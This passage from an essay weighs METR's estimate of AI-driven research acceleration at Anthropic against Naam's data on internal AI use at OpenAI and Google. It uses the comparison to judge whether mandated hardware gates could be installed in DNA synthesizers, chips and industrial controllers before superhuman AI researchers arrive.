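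They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the doubling time will shrink and each gate will provide less time. But the assessment is a shaky basis for a forecast to within a year, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

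*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues the opposite from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google sees. If ability in real work were doubling every four months, a gap that size would mean a delay of 20 or 21 months. Naam finds slower growth, so the delay would be longer. This evidence is closer to real research than a benchmark is, but it covers two companies and, for OpenAI's growth rate, only the months from June to October.

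A superhuman researcher wouldn't automatically be a superhuman hacker, persuader or factory manager, though it could help build an AI that was. If the AI Futures Project is right, a mandate passed in January 2027 would probably not put gates in many machines before such a researcher existed. If Naam is right, governments may have time to gate DNA synthesizers and AI chips, but probably not the industrial controllers that owners keep for decades.
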